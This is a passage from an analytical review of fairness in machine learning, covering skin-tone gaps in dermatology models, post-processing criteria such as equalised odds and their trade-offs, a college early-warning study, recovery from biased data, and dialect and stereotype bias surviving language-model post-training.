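Programs that look for skin cancer in photographs provide a direct test of this advice. For *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022), Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues collected 656 images from Stanford's clinics, each with a biopsy result. They matched the patients with the darkest skin to light-skinned patients who were similar in diagnosis, age and sex. Three well-known programs had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.94 on their original tests but only 0.56 to 0.67 on the new images, and all three did worse on dark skin than on light. One of them, DeepDerm, detected 69 percent of the cancers on light skin and 23 percent of those on dark skin.

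In the earlier *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues tried to fix DeepDerm with a better algorithm. They retrained it on its original images using three methods designed to keep a model accurate across groups. The best method reached an AUC of 0.62 on light skin and 0.50 on dark skin, compared with 0.61 and 0.50 for the ordinary version. The test was not quite fair to the methods, because the original images had no skin-tone labels and the researchers had to use each image's source instead.

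New images worked much better. The researchers had access to the weights of two of the programs, DeepDerm and one named after its training set, HAM 10000, and gave both further training on the Stanford images:

| Program | Light skin, before | Dark skin, before | Light skin, after | Dark skin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

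This fix, made after training, closed the gap with a few hundred pictures because they contained information that the original training sets lacked. *DDI-CoCo* (2024) likewise found that further training on diverse images narrowed the gap between skin tones. The biopsies also mattered, because dermatologists who judged the Stanford images by eye caught 72 percent of the cancers on light skin but 59 percent of those on dark skin. Labels based only on their judgement would have contained more errors for darker-skinned patients.

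Commercial face analysis improved in a similar way after an outside audit. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Each was wrong about more than 20 percent of darker-skinned women and less than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test after the companies had released new versions. Errors on darker-skinned women had dropped from 20.8 to 1.5 percent for Microsoft, from 34.5 to 4.1 percent for Face++ and from 34.7 to 17.0 percent for IBM. Microsoft said it had expanded its training data and improved its classifier, so the audits can't show how much of the improvement came from the data.

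### Which data are missing?

More recent work on skin images still shows performance differences between skin tones. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a review that pooled earlier studies, reported an AUC 0.07 lower on darker skin. General-purpose chatbots have given mixed results. According to *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, another review, one study of OpenAI's GPT-4o found 71 percent accuracy for melanoma on the lightest skin types and 42 percent on the darkest.

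Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang (2026), in *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones*, found no such decline in GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model. They tested it on 460 skin lesions, 92 from each of five skin-tone groups. But from close-ups taken through a skin microscope, it correctly judged whether a lesion was malignant only 56 percent of the time, and roughly half the lesions were malignant. A model that is close to guessing will tend to have similar accuracy for every group, so this result is weak evidence that the problem has been solved.

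*Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) argues that the data may have a larger gap in diseases than in skin tones. Most public collections of skin images consist of possible cancers, whereas many patients in ordinary clinics have eczema, ringworm or other inflammations and infections. The researchers took a model trained on cancer images, kept its internal features fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top. Its accuracy, averaged over categories, was 0.62 on familiar cancer images and 0.21 on a set dominated by other conditions, where guessing among the seven categories would give 0.14. Across the four models tested, accuracy differed by 0.10 to 0.18 between skin tones, and no skin tone consistently had the lowest accuracy. However, the study had only 55 to 77 test images per skin-tone group, so it could easily have missed a consistent effect.

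This may also explain why further training on the Stanford images raised DeepDerm's AUC on light skin from 0.61 to 0.72. The images included uncommon diseases as well as dark skin, so the training could have filled both gaps.

Kunwor and colleagues also tested how much a small amount of new data helps. With ten labelled examples per category, a classifier built on DermLIP, a model trained on a wide range of skin conditions, reached an accuracy of 0.41. With the same number of examples, the cancer model reached only 0.19. The cancer model's features for images of the same unfamiliar condition were barely more alike than its features for images of different conditions, probably because training on cancer had discarded details that help to tell eczema from ringworm. New labels can't restore those details to the features. Retraining the whole network might, since the photographs still contain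 them, but the researchers did not try it.

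## What do adjustments to a finished model's decisions change?

An organisation that can't retrain a model can still change what it does with the outputs, for example by approving some people the model would reject. Researchers call this post-processing. The adjusted decisions contain no more information about each person than the original scores did, so the adjustment mainly changes which people are affected by mistakes.

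### Equalised odds

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed one of the best-known adjustments in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Their criterion, *equalised odds*, requires a model to approve qualified people at the same rate in every group, and unqualified people at the same rate in every group. This is the fairness condition from the previous section with α set to 0.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people apply to a lender, and half of each group is qualified. In group A, the lender's model approves 80 percent of qualified applicants and 20 percent of unqualified ones. In group B, where credit files are thinner, it approves 60 percent of qualified applicants and 30 percent of unqualified ones.

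If the lender sees only the model's decision and the applicant's group, it can choose just two numbers for each group: the share u of the model's approvals that it keeps, and the share v of the model's rejections that it overturns. In group B this gives

share of qualified people approved = 0.6u + 0.4v

share of unqualified people approved = 0.3u + 0.7v

To match group A, these two rates would have to equal 0.8 and 0.2. The only solution is u = 1.6 and v = −0.4, which is impossible because a lender can't keep more than 100 percent of its approvals. Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.3(u − v), so the two rates in group B can be at most 30 percentage points apart, compared with 60 in group A.

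The lender can still equalise the groups by making its decisions about group A worse. It keeps a random 70 percent of the approvals in group A and overturns a random 20 percent of the rejections, which brings group A's rates to 60 and 30 percent.

| | Group A, before | Group A, after | Group B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people approved, of 500 | 400 | 300 | 300 |
| Unqualified people approved, of 500 | 100 | 150 | 150 |
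| Correct decisions, of 1,000 | 800 | 650 | 650 |

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, no other adjustment satisfies equalised odds with fewer mistakes. The adjustment leaves every decision in group B unchanged.

A model that gives scores offers more choices, because the lender can set a different cut-off for each group, but a similar limit applies. Hardt and colleagues show that equalised odds allows only combinations of rates achievable in every group, so the group with the worst predictions determines how good the decisions can be for everyone.

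This isn't because the adjustment comes after training. Hardt and colleagues prove that if the original score is the best possible estimate from the recorded facts, adjusting it gives the best classifier that any method, including retraining, could produce from those facts under equalised odds.

The adjustment also requires data on true outcomes in each group, including people the lender rejected, whose outcomes it usually doesn't know. Wrong labels are another problem. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, point out that when the label is cost, as with the health score described earlier, a hospital could satisfy equalised odds and still select only the sicker members of a minority group.

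Even when the outcomes are correct, the figures may not show whether a correction is fair. Hardt and colleagues describe two worlds. In one, the score combines a person's own record with their group, or with a stand-in for it such as the language they speak at home. In the other, the score depends only on income, which differs between the groups. Equalising the odds removes profiling in the first world, but in the second it treats people with the same income differently. They construct versions of the two worlds in which the outcomes, groups, original scores and corrected scores follow the same statistical pattern, so no test that uses only those quantities can distinguish the worlds.

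### Why fairness measures conflict

Lenders also want scores to be *calibrated*. Of the people the model gives a 70 percent chance of repaying, about 70 percent should repay, whichever group they belong to. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved that calibration usually conflicts with equal treatment of people who have the same outcome. Equal treatment here means that qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and so do unqualified people. A calibrated score can meet both of these conditions only if the two groups have the same share of qualified people, called the base rate, or if prediction is perfect.

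A short calculation shows why. Let b be a group's base rate, y the average score of its qualified members and x the average score of its unqualified members. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

b·y + (1 − b)·x = b

which rearranges, if y is less than 1, to

x / (1 − y) = b / (1 − b)

If half of group A and a fifth of group B are qualified, the right-hand side is 1 for group A and 1/4 for group B. The same x and y can't produce both values. The only exception is x = 0 and y = 1, which means the model predicts everyone's outcome with certainty. The result holds for any method of scoring, including human judgement, and Kleinberg and colleagues show that it also holds approximately when the conditions are approximately met.

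Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, found that calibration is compatible with equalising one type of error across groups, such as the share of qualified people rejected. But they proved that any algorithm that does this is no better than randomising some of an existing model's predictions. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) compares such randomisation with collecting different amounts of information about different groups, which could improve predictions for one group instead of worsening them for the other. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) supports collecting more information, finding that it always improves a lender's selection rule when the lender's predictions are calibrated.

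### Levelling down

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use the term "levelling down" for cases where a fairness method makes a better-served group worse off, even though helping others doesn't require it. They argue that this is especially hard to defend in medicine, where missing more cancers in one group does nothing for patients in another. Some theories of equality might justify it in special cases, but Mittelstadt et al. conclude that developers rarely gather the evidence needed to show this.

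Developers can slip into levelling down because the usual goal, the fewest mistakes overall, may not count against it. Take a weaker criterion that Hardt and colleagues call *equal opportunity*, which requires only that qualified people have the same chance of approval in each group. The lender in the example can satisfy it in two ways:

- *Levelling down.* It keeps a random 75 percent of its approvals in group A. Both groups now have 60 percent of their qualified members approved. The lender makes 275 mistakes in group A and 350 in group B.
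- *Levelling up.* It overturns a random half of its rejections in group B. Both groups now have 80 percent of their qualified members approved. The lender makes 200 mistakes in group A and 425 in group B.

Both add up to 625 mistakes, so a program that minimises the total could return either one. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate instead. For example, requiring the model to approve at least 80 percent of qualified people in every group would rule out levelling down here.

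Levelling up approves 100 more qualified people in group B, but also 175 more unqualified ones, because the model still doesn't separate the two well. That trade-off may be worthwhile in cancer screening, where a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed tumour. It is less favourable in lending, where a default can hurt the borrower as well as the lender.

Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in equalised odds because the lender bears more of the cost of its poor predictions for group B, which gives it a reason to collect better data. This answers part of the criticism if the lender can improve its model, but it is much less persuasive for an organisation that buys its model from someone else.

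### Six adjustments at an Ontario college

Many colleges buy early-warning systems that predict which new students will not finish their programmes, so that advisers can offer help. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested six post-processing methods using 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario, Canada. The researchers could not experiment on the college's own system, so they trained a model of the same general type and treated it as a black box. They evaluated the methods on 42,138 records held out of training.

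In this study, a "positive" prediction means that the student will succeed. A false positive is therefore a struggling student whom the model predicts will do well and advisers never contact. A false alarm, which is usually called a false positive in warning systems, is a false negative here. The table gives the results for domestic and international students without using either term.

| Method | Struggling students missed, domestic | Struggling students missed, international | Successful students flagged, domestic | Successful students flagged, international |
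|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 43.8% | 56.3% | 7.9% | 1.9% |
| GetFair: one new cut-off for everyone | 49.9% | 56.4% | 5.2% | 1.9% |
| Decoupled classifiers: scores rescaled by group | 43.8% | 56.3% | 7.9% | 1.9% |
| Reject option: borderline cases relabelled by group | 38.4% | 58.2% | 11.7% | 1.7% |
| Modification with bias scores: selected predictions flipped | 43.8% | 55.1% | 7.9% | 2.2% |
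| Bias mitigation: predictions replaced if they seem to depend on group | 43.8% | 77.3% | 7.9% | 1.0% |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction: cut-offs aimed at flagging half of each group | 16.4% | 8.7% | 37.1% | 50.0% |

No method reduced both kinds of mistake for either group. The last method missed far fewer struggling students, but only by flagging more than half of all students, too many for the list to be of much use to advisers. McConvey and colleagues calculate that at a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, each adviser would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term.

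The researchers use the phrase "fairness theatre" for adjustments that improve a fairness measure while the mistakes that affect students stay the same or get worse. In their clearest case, modification with bias scores almost eliminated the gender gap in how often the model recognised successful students, but it did so by predicting success for nearly everyone. The share of struggling women whom the model missed rose from 56.1 to 83.7 percent, and the share of struggling men from 40.6 to 73.4 percent.

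Two of the implementations, reject option and bias mitigation, favoured international students because the researchers had programmed both to treat the smallest group as disadvantaged. The model already predicted success for 91.6 percent of international students, compared with 75.6 percent of domestic students, and both methods widened this difference. Bias mitigation changed 706 predictions to success, all for international students, and the published rates imply that about four in five of these students were in fact struggling. The new predictions were more favourable, but they took away the students' chance of being offered help.

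The researchers then reran both methods with the group that had the lower rate of predicted success marked as disadvantaged. Bias mitigation changed nothing. Reject option narrowed the difference from 16.1 to 8.6 points, but the share of struggling domestic students it missed rose from 43.8 to 49.9 percent. So equal rates of predicted success look like a poor goal for this system, especially since the published rates imply that about 66 percent of domestic students and 84 percent of international students actually succeeded.

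Very small groups fared badly under most methods. The college put students with a non-binary or unrecorded gender into one category, which had 42 members in the test data. The model correctly predicted success for 66.7 percent of those who succeeded, and the reject option method raised this to 72.2 percent. That gain comes from a single student, and the method also missed three more struggling students than the original model did.

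The study covers one college and simulates the constraints of buying a system. McConvey and colleagues could not check whether their model's predictions resembled the real model's, and they don't expect the exact figures to apply elsewhere. The college's definition of failure includes transferring to another institution. The researchers also adapted several methods, so the two misdirected corrections are evidence only about the adapted versions. The researchers partly blame the purchasing arrangement for leaving colleges unable to notice such errors. That claim seems too strong, because a college could have found this error by comparing predictions for the two groups before and after the adjustment.

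The model also used only what the college knew when students enrolled. Many working systems update their predictions with attendance and mid-semester grades. This new information about each student could reduce both kinds of mistake at once.

### When adjustment narrows the difference

In the same month, Narla published a more favourable evaluation of one method, which sets a separate cut-off for each group. The 21 test cases used up to three models per dataset, and the datasets covered criminal justice, income, law students, consumer loans, agricultural loans, healthcare and schools. The main measure was the difference between groups in how often the model made a positive prediction. The method narrowed this difference in 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 20 points, and widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it started below 5.

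The clearest successes came from models that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam. The difference between minority and majority students fell from 35 points to 3 in one of them. A second set of three models, trained on the same records, improved by a similar amount, but two of them lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy, while the third lost only 1.

Most of the failures were measurement problems. In four of the five cases where a large difference grew, tiny groups had determined the result. For example, the criminal justice test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. When Narla left out groups of fewer than 30 people, the method narrowed the difference in all four cases. In the fifth case, Narla had chosen the cut-offs using records that the model had almost memorised during training. Choosing them on fresh records solved the problem.

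The consumer loans show that a better fairness figure can mean little. Before the adjustment, one model predicted default for less than 4 percent of borrowers overall, and 2.8 times as often for those in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest. The adjustment brought that ratio close to 1, but the model now predicted default for about 40 percent of borrowers at every income level, when the true overall rate was 20 percent. Some of this shift may be unrelated to fairness, because the method also switched to a different measure of accuracy when it chose the cut-offs. Narla did not test the effect of that switch separately.

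The two studies are compatible. At the Ontario college, the main groups differed by 11 to 16 points, which falls between Narla's two categories, in a range where Narla has little evidence. The studies also use different measures of success. By Narla's main measure, the Ontario method that flagged half of all students succeeded because it cut the difference between domestic and international students from 16 points to 3. Five of Narla's 14 cases with large differences use the same law-student records, so the count of successes relies heavily on one source.

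### Recovering from a known distortion

A fairness rule can sometimes correct for distorted data. Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that, under certain conditions, training on distorted data with an equal-opportunity rule produces the most accurate possible model for the real population.

Suppose group A has 3,000 people and group B has 1,000, and half of each group have strong files. In both groups, 80 percent of people with strong files are qualified, compared with 20 percent of those with weak files. The best rule is to approve everyone with a strong file. But four fifths of the qualified people in group B are missing from the training data, perhaps because earlier lenders discouraged them from applying.

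| In the training data | Qualified | Unqualified |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, strong files | 1,200 | 300 |
| Group A, weak files | 300 | 1,200 |
| Group B, strong files | 80 | 100 |
| Group B, weak files | 20 | 400 |

Unqualified people now outnumber qualified ones even among group B's strong files. A model that minimises mistakes on these data will approve the strong files in group A and reject everyone in group B, making 700 mistakes. The best rule for the real population looks slightly worse because it makes 720 mistakes on the same data.

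Requiring equal opportunity changes the result. The best rule meets this requirement because it approves 80 percent of the recorded qualified people in each group (1,200 of 1,500 in group A and 80 of 100 in group B). A model that rejected everyone in group B would approve none of its qualified members, so it would also have to reject everyone in group A, making 1,600 mistakes. The model therefore uses the best rule, even though most of the qualified people in group B are still missing from its data.

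The same repair can work on a finished model. An ordinary model trained on these data would give group B's strong files a 44 percent chance of being qualified and its weak files a 5 percent chance. A cut-off of 50 percent would reject all of group B's files, but lowering it to 40 percent for that group restores the best rule.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The data for group A are accurate.
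- The best rule approves the same share of people in both groups.
- It is also wrong equally often in both groups, and equally often for every kind of file.
- The distortion affects qualified people in group B at random, whatever their files contain. It may remove them from the data, label them as unqualified, or both. It may also remove unqualified people at random.
- There are unlimited training data.

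Group A must also be large enough, and the outcomes predictable enough, to outweigh the distortion. If r is group B's share of the population, η is how often the best rule is wrong, and β is the share of group B's qualified people who remain in the data, the condition for missing people is

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0

In the example this comes to 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2) = 0.44, so the condition holds easily.

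The result also depends on the choice of fairness rule. Blum and Stangl compared equal opportunity with equalised odds, demographic parity (approving the same share of each group), and reweighting, which gives the remaining qualified people in group B more weight in training. The table shows which remedies can recover the best decision rule.

| Remedy | Qualified people missing | Qualified people mislabelled | Both |
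|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalised odds | Yes | No | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Demographic parity | No | No | No |

Equalised odds fails when people are mislabelled because it also compares how often the model wrongly approves unqualified people in each group. Suppose the example's data include everyone but label half of group B's qualified people as unqualified. The best rule then appears to approve 40 percent of unqualified people in group B but only 20 percent in group A, so equalised odds rules it out. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the positive result to other kinds of data and model, provided that the best model is fair and meets a robustness condition.

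Akpinar and colleagues tested how well recovery works with limited data. They simulated a population in which 20 percent of people belonged to the minority, deleted some of the minority's positive examples, and trained a simple seven-parameter model under equalised odds. Then they measured how often the model made the same decision as the best classifier. Agreement averaged 84 percent with 300 training examples, 94 percent with 3,000 and 98 percent with 30,000. With 300 examples and 90 percent of the minority's positive examples deleted, which would leave only about three of them, agreement for the minority was about 64 percent.

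With 3,000 examples, the fairness rule did worse than no rule when the researchers had deleted 20 percent or less of the minority's positive examples. Even the best classifier in these simulations was wrong 40 percent of the time, so less noisy data would probably require fewer examples. Post-processing gave very similar results to applying the rule during training.

More data did not help when the assumptions were false. With 30,000 examples and base rates of 80 percent in the majority and 50 percent in the minority, the model made the same decision as the best classifier in only 42 percent of minority cases. The best classifier violates equalised odds when base rates differ, so a model that satisfies them can't match it. Akpinar and colleagues also found that agreement on minority cases fell as the difference in label noise between the groups grew, whichever group had the noisier labels.

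Blum and Stangl's theorem does not conflict with the data processing inequality, because knowledge of how the data were distorted is added information. We can't tell from the training data whether the example's world is the real one, because exactly the same table could have come from a world where nobody is missing and only 44 percent of people in group B with strong files are qualified. The equal-opportunity rule would still make the model approve all of them in that world, which would be a mistake.

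Someone who knows that qualified people are missing at random, and that the groups are alike, can work out from the table how many are missing. Group A has as many qualified people as unqualified, while group B has one qualified person for every five unqualified, so four fifths of group B's qualified people must be missing. But evidence that the groups are alike has to come from outside the table. Blum and Stangl point to research showing that groups commit some crimes at similar rates despite very different arrest rates, a similarity that arrest records alone could not have revealed.

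## Does further training remove what a language model picked up in pretraining?

Unlike adjusting a model's decisions, further training changes the model's weights, so it could in principle remove an unwanted association completely. Developers hope for something like this from post-training, which uses people's judgements of good and bad answers to steer a model away from slurs and stereotypes. In tests, post-training has greatly improved answers to direct questions about race but has done much less to reduce associations that show up only indirectly.

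### Overt and covert stereotypes

In a classic sociolinguistics experiment, people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers' characters. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted it to 12 language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each version into an unfinished sentence about what someone who says this tends to be like, and recorded the probability each model gave various adjectives as the next word. The sentences never mentioned race, and both versions of a tweet meant the same thing, so any difference in the probabilities came from the dialect.

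When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4's five strongest associations were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When only the dialect hinted at race, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". GPT-3.5's top associations were also all positive when the prompt named race and all negative when only the dialect revealed it. These were the only two of the 12 models trained on human feedback. Tests with Appalachian English and garbled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the result.

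The covert stereotypes also affected decisions. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7 percent of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment 27.7 percent of the time when the text was in African American English and 22.8 percent when it was in standard English.

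The preprint of the same study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), compares GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, its predecessor, which was trained without human feedback. Crowd workers had rated how favourable each adjective is, from −2 to 2. The average rating of the strongest overt stereotypes rose from −0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. The average for covert stereotypes barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two models may have differed in more than human feedback, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of that feedback.

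The results from Hofmann and colleagues support the claim that post-training did not reach the models' covert stereotypes. The researchers go further and conclude that human feedback taught the models to conceal racism that they keep at a deeper level. But they also consider overt and covert stereotypes to be different kinds of bias, so a model could have lost the first kind, kept the second, and given exactly the same answers. They explain the difference by saying that developers filter and train against overt racism because they know about it, while at the time nobody was doing anything about the covert kind.

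Post-training may add to problems that began in pretraining. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that African American English makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of the documents in major datasets, partly because filters remove it more often than other text. It also cites evidence that reward models, which score a language model's answers during post-training, often give lower scores to text in the dialect.

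The problem persists in models released after GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three post-trained models, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4-class model, on the same 2,019 pairs of tweets. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, and gave the African American English versions lower ratings for intelligence, politeness and articulation and higher ones for aggression. The difference grew when a model received both versions side by side, as it might when ranking job applicants.

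Telling the models which dialect they were reading made the ratings even more unequal. This may not contradict the earlier finding that models are positive when a prompt names race, because the tests differed. Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect and still showed the models the tweet, whereas the earlier study asked about African Americans in general. Their result suggests, however, that mentioning a group is not enough to bring out the favourable answers.

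Kondapally and colleagues also targeted the problem directly by training the model to give the African American English version of each tweet the score it had already given the standard version. This narrowed the difference between the two versions' scores on some traits when the model rated tweets separately, as it had in training, but the improvement did not consistently carry over to side-by-side comparisons.

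### Reading "black" as a colour

Another study, *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025), found that post-training made one kind of stereotype more common. It compared the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B on 9,232 prompts. An explicit prompt asks how far the model agrees that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". An implicit prompt gives the model the same words to match up. An unbiased model would almost never agree with the explicit statements, and would link "black" with the negative word in about half of the implicit prompts.

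Explicit bias fell from 49.6 percent in the base model to 8.1 percent after post-training, while implicit bias rose from 64.1 to 91.4 percent. Some of that rise may be a measurement artifact. Base models follow instructions poorly, so some of the base model's answers may have been close to random, which would pull its score towards 50 percent.

Sun and colleagues propose that the post-trained model stops treating "black" and "white" as races when the context leaves the meaning open. Whatever it learned about avoiding racial bias then has no effect, because nothing in its internal signals marks the question as one about race. They offer three pieces of evidence:

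- *Clearer prompts.* When the researchers replaced the two words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, implicit bias fell to 38.5 percent. When they made it clear that the words were colours, it stayed at 93.6 percent, about the same as in the original test.
- *Internal signals.* In the smaller Llama 3 8B, they copied the signal for "black" or "white" out of an implicit prompt and into a question about whether a blank refers to race or colour. In the post-trained model, this pushed the answer towards colour, by almost exactly as much as a signal from a prompt that was openly about colours. In the base model, the push was slight and went towards race.
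- *A change to those signals.* They replaced the signals for the two words with ones taken from the phrase "Race: black and white". Implicit bias in the post-trained 8B model fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. The change worked best in the model's early layers.

Adding information about race to the model's internal signals made its answers less biased. The fixes for word vectors took the opposite approach and tried to delete information about gender.

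There is good evidence that the model reads "black" and "white" as colours, which weakens the claim that racial bias increased. English uses black for guilt and gloom and white for innocence, and many revolvers are black. If the model is matching colours to words, the score of 91.4 percent may partly measure colour symbolism. The experiment with altered signals fits both racial bias and colour symbolism, since telling the model that the words are races would also stop it from answering about colours. When names made race unmistakable, the post-trained model showed a slight bias in the opposite direction. The dialect studies don't have this ambiguity, so they are better evidence that racial stereotypes survive post-training.

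The form of the test also matters in newer models, though not always in the way one study's abstract suggests. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with about 45,000 prompts. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI safety tools. Their abstract reports that models counter stereotypes when a question is openly about bias and reproduce them when it is not. But in the most explicit task, choosing which of two people should get a position or a resource, the models picked the stereotyped option 98 percent of the time when they agreed to choose. On sentence completion, which the researchers class as implicit, the figure was about 82 percent.

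The refusal rates are more informative. The models refused 13.6 percent of fill-in-the-blank prompts that paired a race with a negative description, but only 3.4 percent of those with a positive one. When they answered, they nearly always chose the expected group for both kinds of prompt. This suggests that post-training taught the models to decline some questions but left their answers to the rest unchanged. But some of the prompts are poor tests of prejudice. One asks which caste's member "was considered pure and sacred", and an unprejudiced person who knew the history of caste would also answer "Brahmin".

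### Which stage of training decides?

These studies compare models before and after post-training, but they can't show how much of a bias comes from each stage. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the two with a method they call cross-tuning. They took two open base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the two sets of example instructions and answers used to turn them into assistants, and trained each model on each set three times with different random choices. Models trained on the same set should resemble each other if biases come from the instruction data, while models with the same base should resemble each other if biases come from pretraining.

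The researchers measured 32 cognitive biases, errors of judgement that psychologists first described in people. In a test of anchoring, for example, the model decides how much of a budget to allocate. One version of the prompt starts with a question about whether the model intends to allocate more than 74 percent. The score, from −1 to 1, measures how far this irrelevant question moves the answer in the expected direction.

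OLMo and T5 suited the experiment because their original post-trained versions had opposite biases on some tests. On one test of belief bias, in which a conclusion's plausibility affects whether the model accepts the argument as valid, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. After the swap, most models built on OLMo still scored negative on this test and a similar one, and most built on T5 still scored positive.

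The same held across all 32 biases. Itzhak and colleagues grouped the models in different ways and scored each grouping, with scores close to 1 when groups are compact and far apart and close to 0 when they overlap. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by base model, 0.028 by instruction set, and 0.014 at random. So the base model mattered more than the instruction data, but the groups still overlapped heavily. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other people had trained.

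Cross-tuning compares whole base models, and OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in pretraining data, so the experiment can't show that the data caused the difference. For these two models, the researchers also trained only a small set of added parameters and cut one instruction set from 15 million examples to 350,000. Both choices gave the instruction data less chance to have an effect.

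Before any instruction tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 on the belief test and T5 scored −0.03, which is almost no bias in either. The bias became visible only with further training, and its direction depended on the base model. This complicates the idea that pretraining "planted" the biases. Itzhak and colleagues call the base model's contribution a latent bias. That is a reasonable interpretation, but a latent bias in this sense is a tendency to respond to later training in a certain way, not a hidden belief.

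Yahia and colleagues looked for the internal causes of stereotypes, which, as described earlier, models pick up very early in pretraining. To find out what post-training does to them, they worked with sentences such as the one about "lazy" or "diligent" Italians in three steps:

1. They added noise to the model's input for the word that names the group, which weakened the preference for the stereotype.
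2. They restored the original internal signals at one place at a time, to see which ones brought the preference back.
3. They repeated the restoration with signals from the other version of the model, using the base model's signals to repair the post-trained model and the reverse.

The borrowed signals worked about as well as the model's own, so the base and post-trained versions produce the stereotyped preference in nearly the same places and with nearly interchangeable signals. The strength of the preference changed a little. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14.1 percent in OLMo 2 and fell by 8.9 percent in Llama 3.2. For race, it fell slightly in all three model families.

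This is stronger evidence that the stereotypes persist than a sentence test alone, though the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers used the post-trained versions as their developers had released them, so the experiment shows what ordinary post-training leaves in place, but not what training aimed at these particular stereotypes would do.

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. Their own experiments on pretraining data show how hard that would be. They compared 25 models with 1 billion parameters each, which differed only in the recipe for their training data, and found that changes to the recipe had mixed effects:

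- Leaving out text from Reddit brought gender scores closer to neutral on both of the study's tests, but moved race scores in opposite directions on the two.
- Models trained on either of two large collections of text preferred the stereotype in 61.0 and 61.9 percent of cases on one test. A model trained on a mixture with three quarters from the second collection did so in 63.5 percent.
- Keeping only the documents that a quality filter ranked highest raised the score on the other test by 3.7 points for one collection and lowered it by 1.9 points for another.

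Chance may account for some of these differences. In a separate comparison of ten models that differed only in their random choices during training, the overall score on the second test varied by about 4 points, and the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points. None of the recipes was designed to reduce stereotypes. The results rule out relying on cleaner data in general to reduce them, but a recipe designed for that purpose might still work.

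### When further training overrides or creates a bias

An older study, *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022), reached almost the opposite conclusion about where bias comes from. It used RoBERTa, a language model that people typically train further for one narrow task. One task was to identify a person's occupation from an online biography, as in the erasure experiments described earlier. The other was to flag abusive comments by Wikipedia editors.

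Before the task training, the researchers added random noise to the pretrained model's word vectors, subtracted the directions associated with bias, or skipped pretraining altogether. These changes hardly affected how the final classifiers treated different groups. At every strength of debiasing, the occupation classifier recognised surgeons about 1.3 times as often when the biography had originally used "he" as when it had used "she". A classifier with no pretraining was less accurate overall (80.4 percent against 86.3 percent) but had nearly the same pattern of differences between occupations.

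The make-up of the task data predicted differences in the classifier's success rate between women and men much better than the pretrained model's associations did. When women's share of the biographies for an occupation was 10 percent higher, the classifier's success rate for women relative to men was 6.5 percent higher. A large reduction in the pretrained model's gender association corresponded to a change of only 0.5 percent in that relative rate.

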